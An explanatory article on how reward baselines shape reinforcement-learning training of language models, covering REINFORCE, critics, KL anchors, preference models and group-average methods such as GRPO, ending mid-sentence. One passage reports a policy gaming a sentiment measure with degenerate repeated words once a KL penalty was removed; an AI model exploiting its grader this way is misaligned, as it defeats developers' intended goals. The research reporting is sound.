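# What Baseline Decides That a Model Output Counts as Good or Bad During Training

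## How training tells a model that an answer was good or bad

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, and most then add reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes its own answers to prompts, and a grader gives each answer a numerical score. An optimizer then adjusts the network's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

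Whether a grade is high or low depends on what it is compared with. A grade of 0.8 is excellent if a typical answer earns 0.2 but disappointing if a typical answer earns 0.95. Training methods therefore subtract a second number, the baseline, from the grade. Training then makes an answer more likely if its grade is above the baseline and less likely if its grade is below it. Developers have used predicted scores, averages over several answers, fixed thresholds and another model's probabilities as baselines. The choice of baseline strongly affects some parts of the outcome and barely affects others.

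### One prompt, three answers

The model being trained is called the policy, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. A grader gives each answer a score called the reward, $r(x,y)$. For mathematics or programming tasks, the grader may be a program that checks the result or runs the code. When quality is a matter of opinion, the grader is usually a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

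Real prompts have astronomically many possible answers, but three are enough to do the arithmetic by hand:

| Answer | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0 |
| Adequate | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Excellent | 0.1 | 1 |

The average reward is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.42$, and the goal of training is to raise it. In general the average is $\sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y)$. Its gradient, the direction in which to move the network's parameters so that the average rises fastest, is $\sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi(y|x)$. Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so the method needs a form that a handful of samples can estimate. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, the sum turns into an average over answers that the policy itself draws:

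$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y|x) \,\big]$$

Training samples an answer, finds the direction of parameter change that would make it more probable, multiplies that direction by the reward, and takes a small step. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so in the simplest version every token gets the same multiplier, including tokens that had nothing to do with the answer's success.

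Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave this rule its name, REINFORCE, and a general form with one more ingredient:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\alpha$ for the step size and $b$ for the baseline. People now usually call the difference $r - b$ the advantage. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, for every method in this family, the gradient gives a direction, and a positive multiplier makes the sampled answer more likely while a negative one makes it less likely.

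Williams proved that the average update moves the model toward higher expected reward for any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the answer just drawn. Williams noted that the theorem gives no reason to prefer one baseline over another. The first worked examples in the paper all set $b$ to 0.

### Zero is also a choice

A baseline of 0 affects training, even though it looks like no baseline at all. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score for each of the three answers and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the sum of the exponentials). REINFORCE then changes the drawn answer's score by $\alpha(r-b)(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is that answer's probability, and moves every other answer's score in the opposite direction by $\alpha(r-b)$ times that other answer's probability.

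Suppose the policy draws the adequate answer. With $b = 0$, its score rises by $0.48\alpha$ and the wrong answer's score falls by $0.40\alpha$. The excellent answer's score also falls, by $0.08\alpha$, because the policy happened to draw the adequate answer instead. With $b = 0.9$, the same draw lowers the adequate answer's score by $0.06\alpha$ and raises the other two. The update contains no information about which of those two is better, so most of the rise ($0.05\alpha$) goes to the wrong answer because it is more probable than the excellent one.

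When all rewards are positive and the baseline is 0, training treats every action the policy draws as good. Lecture notes from Stanford University give an example with two actions that yield a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.96 and 0.94. Nearly every draw yields a 1, which raises the score of the drawn action and lowers the other's. The probability of choosing the better action fluctuates erratically and does not reliably settle where it should, though smaller steps reduce the fluctuation.

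When the baseline follows the rewards, learning no longer depends on their level. McGill University's *Multi-arm Bandits* (2022), a set of lecture slides, reproduces a standard textbook test with ten actions in which the designers raised the typical payoff from 0 to 4. With the running average of past rewards as the baseline, this change had no effect on learning because the baseline rose by the same amount.

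Language-model training mostly uses two refinements of that idea. A value baseline is the reward the current policy can expect on this prompt, often predicted by a second network called the critic. A group average is the mean reward of several answers the policy sampled for the same prompt. In the example, both would ideally equal 0.42. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, adds a practical reason to subtract the expected reward. The expected reward is about as large as the rewards themselves, so subtracting it keeps the difference, and therefore the steps, small.

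### Whose answers, and how far the policy may move

Pure REINFORCE is an on-policy method, meaning it assumes that the current policy generated the answers it learns from. Off-policy training uses answers from an older copy of the policy or from a different model, and whichever model produced them is called the behavior policy. On-policy training can become slightly off-policy in practice, because generating text is slow and engineers often take several steps on each batch of answers. After the first step, the policy being updated is no longer exactly the one that wrote them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in much of the early work on language models, corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the behavior policy. It also clips that ratio to limit how much one batch can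 change the policy.

A different safeguard limits how far the policy can travel over the whole of training. It compares the policy with a reference model $\rho$, usually a frozen copy of the model that training started from, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. If the policy in the example moved from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), its divergence from its starting point would be about 0.26. If it put all its probability on the excellent answer, the divergence would be $\log 10$, or about 2.3.

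Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built this into the reward. Their team at OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. For each answer the optimizer received

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \rho(y|x)\big]$$

The second term, averaged over the policy's own answers, is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. This kind of penalty is called a KL anchor, and $\beta$ sets its strength. When the researchers removed the penalty in these experiments and trained on an automatic measure of sentiment, the policy produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the measure apparently rated as very happy. KL anchors have since become less common. Lambert notes that many recipes for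 training reasoning models, where a program checks the answers, switch them off.

### Preference data has no zero

Human judgment lacks the natural scale of a checker that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In an earlier version of their project, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers for marks from 1 to 10. Good labelers often used the scale differently from one another, and their marks drifted over the course of training as they adjusted to the changing quality of what they read, which in effect moved their baseline. The team switched to asking which of four continuations was best.

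Comparisons are steadier, but they leave something out. The standard way to turn them into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Developers fit the reward model so that these probabilities match the recorded choices. In the running example, people would prefer the excellent answer to the adequate one 55% of the time and the adequate one to the wrong one 69% of the time. Subtracting 0.9 from all three rewards gives −0.9, −0.1 and 0.1. The differences between rewards stay the same, and so do the predicted preferences, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two versions. Yet REINFORCE with a baseline of 0 would make the adequate answer more likely under the original rewards and less likely under the shifted ones.

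The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result that adding any constant to all the rewards for one prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, and the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. More data does not determine the constant, since *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, even with enough comparisons, a fitted reward model converges to the true reward only up to an additive constant. Fitting the model to absolute ratings would determine it, as *Poolwise* (2026) shows, because a squared-error loss pulls the reward level for each prompt toward the average rating people gave for that prompt. But that level is then only as reliable as the ratings, which can drift, as Ziegler's team saw.

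*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and the reward model learned from every pair in the ranking through the loss $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the reward for the preferred answer and $r_l$ the reward for the other. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change this loss, so the developers have to set the zero point themselves. Before starting reinforcement learning, the team added a bias to the reward model so that answers written by human labelers scored 0 on average.

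In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 over answers from the original, untuned model. An answer better than that model's average but worse than a typical human demonstration gets a positive reward under this convention and a negative one under the 2022 convention.

This shift probably had little effect on what InstructGPT learned. Its training used PPO with a critic, and once the critic's predictions include the same shift, the constant cancels out when the baseline is subtracted from the reward. The shift matters more when another fixed number enters the calculation. Ziegler and colleagues gave a flat reward of −1 to any continuation without a sentence ending in the right place. On their scale, that was one standard deviation below the original model's average. If the reward model's scores had clustered around −5, the same −1 would have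 been well above a typical score, and training would have encouraged the model to ignore the rule.

A single bias also cannot set the right level for every prompt. A second prompt might have three answers with the same probabilities but rewards of 3, 3.8 and 4, because the reward model added an arbitrary constant of 3 to each. A baseline averaged over both prompts would be 1.92. All three answers to the first prompt would fall below it, and all three answers to the second, including the wrong one, would be above it. Computing a separate baseline for each prompt avoids this, because the constant is in both the reward and the average and cancels out.

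### The night good and bad changed places

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward while a model was being trained to write text with positive sentiment. The bug was introduced when the code was reorganized. Flipping the reward would ordinarily have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model learned to write negative text in natural English.

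The formula for $R$ suggests how two errors could combine this way. Negating all of $R$ rewards the model for moving away from the original model, and the text becomes incoherent. Flipping the sign of the KL term a second time makes it a penalty again, which leaves $-r - \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$, where only the reward is reversed. OpenAI's account does not detail the code, but this reading fits the outcome.

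The researchers had instructed labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, even cheerful ones. With the sign reversed, the lowest-rated text earned the highest reward, so the model soon wrote only explicit material, rather than merely gloomy prose, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They later suggested giving labelers a way to stop a training run, like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line halt production.

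A better baseline cannot correct rewards whose sign has been flipped. Flipping the sign of the rewards in the running example makes them 0, −0.8 and −1, with an average of −0.42. Subtracting that average gives the wrong answer an advantage of +0.42, the adequate one −0.38 and the excellent one −0.58, each the opposite of what it should be. Changing the baseline only moves the cutoff between good and bad answers and leaves their ranking by reward unchanged.

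### Direction, size and destination

Three questions about an answer sound alike and have different replies: which way one sample pushes it, how hard, and whether it ends training more probable than it began. The multiplier $r - b$ settles the direction and scales the force. Here it is for three baselines:

| Answer | Baseline 0 | Baseline 0.42 | Baseline 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | −0.42 | −0.90 |
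| Adequate | +0.80 | +0.38 | −0.10 |
| Excellent | +1.00 | +0.58 | +0.10 |

The weights change in size from column to column, and the adequate answer's weight also changes sign between the second column and the third. Drawing the wrong answer produces no update when the baseline is 0, but when the baseline is 0.9, the wrong answer's weight is the largest of the three in magnitude.

Averaged over the policy's own draws, the adequate answer's score rises by $0.152\alpha$ per step under all three baselines. This holds even with a baseline of 0.9, where each draw of the adequate answer lowers its score. Those draws lower it by $0.024\alpha$ on average, and draws of the excellent answer lower it by another $0.004\alpha$. But half of all draws are of the wrong answer, and each of those sharply lowers the wrong answer's score and raises the others, which adds $0.18\alpha$ to the adequate answer's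 score on average.

An answer that becomes more likely early in training can still end up less likely than it started. A policy trained only to maximize average reward ends with all its probability on the excellent answer. Once the excellent answer is more than four times as likely as the wrong one, the average reward exceeds 0.8. From then on, training pushes the adequate answer's probability down on average, even though its reward is still 0.8. With a KL anchor, the adequate answer keeps some of its probability, and how much depends on $\beta$ and the reference model.

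## The value baseline and why it matters when samples are few

The adequate answer's score rose by an average of $0.152\alpha$ per step whether the baseline was 0, 0.42 or 0.9. The average had to be the same by Williams's theorem, because the policy drew the answers itself and none of the baselines depended on which answer it drew.

### Why the baseline drops out of the average

Weaver and Tao (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a proof that fits on one line. Subtracting $b$ from the reward changes the expected update by $-b$ times the average of $\nabla \log \pi$, and that average is zero:

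$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big] = b\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)} = b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y|x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so adding the same $b$ to every answer's reward does not change the expected update to the policy. The first step of the proof weights each answer by its probability under the policy being trained, so the proof fails when a different model wrote the answers. The second step moves $b$ outside the sum, which is valid if $b$ differs from prompt to prompt or changes between updates, but not if it depends on the sampled answer. For example, if $b$ is the sampled answer's own reward, every multiplier is zero and the policy never changes.

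For the softmax policy of the running example, with one adjustable score $\theta_k$ per answer, the expected push has a simple form. Averaging REINFORCE's changes to answer $k$'s score over all possible draws gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta_k]}{\alpha} = \pi_k\,(r_k - b) - \pi_k\sum_y \pi_y\,(r_y - b) = \pi_k\,(r_k - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_y \pi_y r_y$$

The two $b$'s cancel, and the policy's average reward $\bar r$ takes their place. Even someone who trains with a baseline of 0 is therefore, on average, comparing each answer with $\bar r$. In the running example $\bar r$ is 0.42:

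| Answer | Probability | Reward minus average | Expected push on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.42 | −0.210 |
| Adequate | 0.4 | +0.38 | +0.152 |
| Excellent | 0.1 | +0.58 | +0.058 |

The excellent answer has the largest advantage but gets the smallest push on its score, because the policy draws it only one time in ten. An answer's probability also depends on the other answers' scores, and in a real network the answers share parameters, so raising one answer's score also raises the scores of similar answers. The baseline still cancels in both cases, because Weaver and Tao's proof doesn't depend on how the policy produces its probabilities.

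The value baseline, $\bar r$, is the baseline for which every draw pushes the drawn answer's score in the same direction as the average does.

### How far one draw can stray

Training sees a batch of draws and never the average itself. A standard measure of the resulting noise is the variance of the update: the average squared distance between the update from one draw and the expected update. For the running example, with $\alpha = 1$, it comes to:

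| Baseline | Variance of a one-draw update |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.42 (the value) | 0.043 |
| 0.55 | 0.033 |
| 0.9 | 0.103 |

Averaging $B$ independent draws divides the variance by $B$, so to get an equally precise update, a developer who leaves the baseline at 0 needs almost five times as many answers as one who subtracts 0.42. With enough answers, the difference stops mattering.

The smallest variance in the table belongs to 0.55, which comes from the formula

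$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2\big]}$$

The baseline $b^*$ is an average of the rewards that gives extra weight to answers with long update vectors, which in a softmax policy are the improbable ones. The squared length is 1.22 for the excellent answer and 0.42 for the wrong one, so $b^*$ is higher than the plain average.

Weaver and Tao credit Dayan with finding in 1990 that, when there are two actions, the best baseline weights each action's reward by the *other* action's probability. They extended the analysis to tasks in which rewards keep arriving over time. In these tasks, the constant baseline that minimizes variance approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor (how much later rewards count) approaches 1. In a test system with three states, the best constant baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward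 at a discount factor of 0.4 and nearly equal to it at 0.99.

### Equal variance, opposite outcomes

For a long time, researchers justified using a baseline mainly as a way to reduce variance. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment in which variance could not explain any effect of the baseline. They used a three-armed bandit, a problem with three possible actions ("arms"), and fixed the rewards at 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy started with about 0.6% of its probability on the best arm, 12% on the second and 88% on the arm with no reward.

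The training method was natural policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. For a softmax policy, this amounts to dividing the drawn arm's update by its probability:

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \alpha\,\frac{r_a - b}{\pi_a}$$

Rarely chosen arms get large steps. On average, each arm's score changes by $\alpha(r_a - b)$. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change a softmax policy, so the baseline $b$ again has no effect on the expected change in the policy.

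Variance is a parabola in $b$ with its lowest point at $b^*$, so the baselines $b^* - \tfrac12$ and $b^* + \tfrac12$ have the same variance. Chung and colleagues plotted 15 runs with each. With the lower baseline, policies quickly became nearly deterministic, and some settled on the 0.7 arm. With the higher one, every run reached the best arm, though sometimes more slowly.

The baseline $b$ affects the sign of individual updates. When the baseline is low, $r - b$ is usually positive, so whatever the policy just sampled becomes more likely, the policy samples it again, and it becomes more likely still. Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. When the baseline is high, $r - b$ is usually negative, so the latest sample becomes less likely and the policy moves on to others, which they call non-committal behavior.

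The problem is easiest to see in a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0. With $b = -1$, the multipliers are +2 for the better arm and +1 for the worse, so drawing either arm makes it more likely to be drawn again. Chung and colleagues ran 100 trainings of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. As the step size grew, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the worse arm, even though the expected update favored the better arm at every step of every run. They also prove that with any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size, there is a positive probability of drawing the worse arm forever. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 removes this risk, because drawing the worse arm then lowers its score.

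Minimizing the variance is safe with two arms but may not be with three. In the same three-armed experiment, some runs with the minimum-variance baseline $b^*$ also settled on the 0.7 arm. Under natural gradient, $b^*$ weights each reward by the inverse of the arm's probability, so it mostly reflects the arms that the policy rarely picks. At the starting policy, $b^*$ is about 0.98, which is harmless. But if training reaches a policy with 5% on the best arm, 94% on the second and 1% on the worthless one, the worthless arm dominates the calculation and $b^*$ drops to 0.17. Every draw of the 0.7 arm then has a multiplier of +0.53, and the policy settles on that arm. The value baseline at the same point is 0.708, slightly above 0.7, so the same draw lowers that arm's score a little.

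Chung and colleagues proved that a policy trained with the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of failing to reach the best arm in this bandit. They also proved that with a baseline between the best and second-best rewards, the policy reaches the best arm with probability 1, despite the larger variance, because every update makes that arm more likely, whichever arm was drawn. Such a baseline is of little practical use because choosing it requires knowing the top two rewards in advance. However, all 15 runs with the ordinary value baseline also reached the best arm.

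The same pattern appeared in a task with many steps, a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms. Goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 were in the two rooms next to the start, and one worth 1 was in the farthest room. Lower baselines made the policy lose its randomness sooner and tended to lower its returns. With a baseline 1 below $b^*$, training got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Policies trained with higher baselines earned more, although they did not fully converge on the best route.

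It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. Chung and colleagues proved that ordinary policy gradient converges in probability to the better arm in the two-armed problem, although in their experiments a negative baseline could still keep the policy near the worse arm. Language-model training normally uses optimizers such as AdamW. These rescale updates, as natural gradient does, but by a different rule, so neither theorem applies directly.

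### How quickly a policy may become certain

A policy stuck on a bad arm always has some chance of drawing another, but it can stay stuck forever if that chance shrinks fast enough. If the chance of escape is 1/2 on the first draw, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, the probability of never escaping is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac78\times\cdots$, or about 0.29. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of still being stuck after $n$ draws is $1/(n+1)$, which falls to zero as $n$ grows.

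*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) showed that the baseline determines which of these cases applies. With natural gradient, positive rewards and no baseline, repeated draws of one arm shrink the probabilities of all the others exponentially fast, so the policy can stay on a bad arm forever. With the policy's true expected reward as the baseline, the probabilities of the other arms shrink no faster than in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, and the policy keeps sampling every arm.

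With the policy's expected reward as the baseline, updates toward an arm shrink as the policy puts more probability on it, because the expected reward approaches that arm's reward. Suppose the policy puts 99% on the 0.7 arm, 0.9% on the worthless one and 0.1% on the best. Its expected reward is 0.694, so drawing the 0.7 arm again has a multiplier of 0.006, whereas without a baseline it would be 0.7. If the best arm then gains enough probability to lift the expected reward above 0.7, the multiplier turns negative and the 0.7 arm starts to lose probability.

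Mei and colleagues proved that natural gradient with this baseline reaches the best policy with probability 1, and that the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Variance cannot explain this result, because the variance of natural gradient grows without limit as the policy approaches a deterministic one, with or without the baseline.

Even with this guarantee, the policy can take a long time to reach the best action. One simulation had 20 actions with noisy rewards. The best action had an average reward of about 0.97 and the runner-up 0.95, and the policy started with 88% of its probability on the runner-up. Its average reward stayed near 0.95 for about 8 million steps before it moved to the best action. The proofs also assume that the baseline is the exact expected reward, which no one has when training a language model.

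Chung and Thomas worked on both papers, so this one is better read as a continuation of the earlier one than as an independent check. Both groups argue that low variance is the wrong goal and that the danger is a loop in which the policy reinforces whatever it happens to draw. Chung and colleagues stress the sign of the multiplier and want mediocre draws to count as bad. Mei and colleagues show that a mediocre draw can have a positive multiplier without trapping the policy, as long as the multiplier shrinks fast enough as the policy becomes more certain.

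### Critics and their mistakes

For a language model, the expected reward has to be estimated. PPO does this with the critic, typically a copy of the language model that outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities. The critic reads the prompt and the answer so far, written $s_t$, and predicts the final reward, $V(s_t)$. In the simplest version, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

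where $R$ is the reward for the finished answer. The text before a token is fixed by the time the policy draws it, so $V(s_t)$ is a legitimate baseline.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that, with a value baseline, tokens in the same answer can have advantages with opposite signs. For example, if an answer earns 0.8 and the critic predicts 0.42 at the start, the first token has an advantage of +0.38. If a promising step then raises the prediction to 0.95, the next token has an advantage of −0.15, because the answer earned less than the critic predicted at that point.

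A critic's error can also reverse the sign of an advantage. If the critic predicts 0.9 for the running example, where the true expectation is 0.42, the adequate answer's advantage changes from +0.38 to −0.10. By the proof above, this error adds noise but does not change the expected update.

When rewards are only 0 or 1, a critic whose predictions stay between 0 and 1 cannot flip the sign of $R - V$, but it can distort the magnitude. Suppose a prompt has a true success rate of 0.2 and the critic predicts 0.6. Each failure then gets an advantage of −0.6 instead of −0.2, and each success gets +0.4 instead of +0.8. *Start Classifying* (2026) reports that standard critics became overconfident on partial answers that were likely to fail. It instead uses a critic that predicts a probability distribution over possible values, and PPO uses only the mean of that distribution. On five sets of competition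 mathematics problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 15.88% to 18.74%.

The damage is greater when the critic's predictions replace part of the reward. Many PPO systems judge a token partly by how much it changed the critic's prediction, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, without waiting for the answer to end. This is called bootstrapping, and the parameter $\lambda$ controls how much of it is used. At $\lambda = 1$ only the real reward counts, and lower values rely more on the critic. Even at $\lambda = 0.95$, the real reward's weight for a token 1,000 tokens before the end is $0.95^{1000}$, less than one part in $10^{22}$. The critic's errors then no longer average out, so the sign of a token's advantage can be wrong even on average.

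Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether critics predict such changes correctly. They stopped answers to mathematics problems at nine points, had the policy finish each answer 128 times from every point, and counted the successes. In one answer, the policy correctly found that $\sin^2 x = 0$ but then wrongly concluded that $x = 0$ was the only solution. That step cut the estimated chance of success by 0.992, yet the critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Overall, the critic got the direction of change right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint, about as often as guessing would, and 45.91% at the last. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a related failure, in which predictions stay comparatively flat while the real chance of success changes sharply.

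Wang and colleagues redesigned the critic so that it outputs a change at each token and adds the changes up. By Bayes' rule, a token shifts the log-odds of success by

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{token}\mid\text{success})}{\Pr(\text{token}\mid\text{failure})}$$

so a running sum is the natural form for the prediction. Average mathematics scores rose by 7.0 points over ordinary PPO for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 8.4 for one with 8 billion. The signs of the advantages also agreed with the estimates from finished answers 15.3 to 19.9 percentage points more often.

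Better tracking may be only part of the explanation. The new critic's output always lies between 0 and 1, which by itself prevents sign flips when rewards are 0 or 1. In a comparison with the policy held fixed, the accuracy of the predicted directions rose only from 50.70% to 52.71%, still close to chance.

*EasyPPO* (2026) traces part of PPO's instability to prompts with very noisy rewards, which can dominate the critic's training. Its method gives those prompts less weight and also trains the critic on answers that were cut off at the length limit. Its best validation scores were higher than ordinary PPO's by a relative 14.89% in coding, 2.28% in mathematics and 9.47% in web-search tasks.

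### Critics that can see the solution

Since developers need the critic only during training, they can show it information that the policy never sees. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that this leaves the expected update unchanged if the extra information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. A reference solution meets this condition, as do other answers to the same prompt together with their rewards. The grader's comments on the current answer do not, because they depend on the tokens still to come.

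Experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model tested the idea. In Sudoku, the model filled in one cell per turn, with up to 32,768 tokens per puzzle. An ordinary critic did worse than the average reward of the four attempts at each puzzle. A critic given the completed grid did better than both, presumably because an ordinary critic has to partly solve the puzzle to judge a move. On a task about predicting what programs do, a critic given three other answers to the same problem and their rewards also outperformed both alternatives. The experiments used only two or three random seeds, and Sudoku training used six eight-GPU machines with a critic but four with the average.

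A useful check on any critic is its explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic no better than a constant. Below 0, the critic is adding noise. *EVPO* (2026) finds that its sign reliably predicts whether the critic helps or hurts, and switches to an average of rewards when it is not positive. Venkatraman and colleagues blend the two baselines instead. They begin with the average of the sibling answers' rewards and shift weight to the critic as its predictions improve. The blend did better than the ordinary critic on all four tasks, though on Sudoku it still fell short of the plain average.

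Changing the baseline can change the result of training even when the expected update stays the same. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), showing the critic the reference answer made the training reward rise faster, but the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, peaked earlier. The paper takes this as a sign of overfitting to a small set of problems.

### Fewer answers per update

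It is also possible to have a separate baseline for each token without a critic. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, adapted the variance-minimizing formula to long answers. At each position, their baseline is an average of the rewards of several answers to the same prompt, weighted by how much squared update length each answer has built up so far. Computing the true lengths would be too expensive, so they approximate each token's contribution by

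$$1 - 2\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The model has already computed these probabilities. A token the model was sure of contributes almost nothing, and a surprising one contributes more than 1.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method reached 30.31% on AIME 2025, against 25.31% for GRPO, which uses the plain average. It performed about as well with four answers per prompt as with 32, and using four cut the number of generated tokens by 66% in ordinary problem solving and by 68% when the model could also run code. These are peak scores from each run, but the training curves also show the rival methods collapsing after a sudden surge in the size of the updates. Reducing variance therefore helped here. Chung and colleagues' bandit counterexample shows that minimum variance can lead a natural-gradient policy to the wrong arm, but noise can still do harm,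 and it was the more pressing problem in long answers.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, tested the effect of sample size directly in more than 1,200 training runs, comparing critics with group averages. They approximate how well an update from $B$ answers lines up with the true gradient by

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is the alignment that remains when the noise is gone. Bootstrapping from a critic lowers $\nu$, but the critic's errors lower $c$ as well. Suppose a critic has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$ and a group average has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. At 10 answers per update the critic is ahead, 0.24 to 0.10. At 10,000 it is behind, 0.80 to 0.95, and the lines cross at 1,500.

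The experiments broadly followed this pattern. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, critics generally did better at small batch sizes. At about 1,000 answers per update, the group average overtook the most heavily bootstrapped critic but only matched those that relied more on the real reward. For a model working at a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, the two methods drew level only at about 2,000 answers, the largest batch tested, with one training run per setting. All the critics were given information hidden from the policy, so an ordinary critic might lose its lead at a smaller batch size.

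Longer tasks generally favored the critic. In a five-step simulated pendulum task, the group average was already ahead with four attempts per update. In a simulated running robot task with 200 steps per attempt, two of the three critic settings were still ahead with 65,536.

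## The average of a group of answers as the baseline

The average score of a group of answers to the same prompt can replace the critic's estimate as the baseline, which removes the need for a second network. The best-known method that does this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so dropping the critic saves a lot of memory. The drawback is that developers need more samples. Lambert notes that they often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

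### From rewards to advantages

For each prompt, GRPO samples $G$ answers, collects their rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$\mu = \frac{r_1 + \cdots + r_G}{G}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(r_1-\mu)^2 + \cdots + (r_G-\mu)^2}{G}}, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Every token of answer $i$ then gets the advantage $A_i$, and the update uses PPO's clipped probability ratio. Here are two groups of four that the policy in the running example might draw:

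| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of adequate | Advantage of excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 wrong, 1 adequate, 1 excellent | 0.45 | 0.456 | +0.77 | +1.21 |
| 3 adequate, 1 excellent | 0.85 | 0.087 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The adequate answer gets a reward of 0.8 in both groups, but training makes it more likely in one and less likely in the other. This happens because subtracting the mean gives its advantage a different sign in each group. Dividing by the standard deviation changes only the size of the advantage, sometimes drastically. The excellent answer beats the mean by 0.55 in the upper row and by only 0.15 in the lower one, but its advantage is larger in the lower row because the rewards there are so close together. Murphy warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make updates unstable.

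*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation removes all information about the size of the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 0.80 and 0.81 produce advantages of −1 and +1, and so do rewards of 0 and 1.

### Leaving one answer out, or averaging the whole batch

The group mean includes the reward of the answer it judges, so it breaks the condition that the baseline must not depend on the sampled answer. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) proposed for training language models on human feedback, avoids this by averaging only the other answers:

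$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

The policy draws the other answers independently, so their rewards carry no information about answer $i$, and Williams's theorem applies exactly.

In practice the two baselines are almost the same. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a short proof. The group's rewards add up to $r_i + (G-1)b_i$, so

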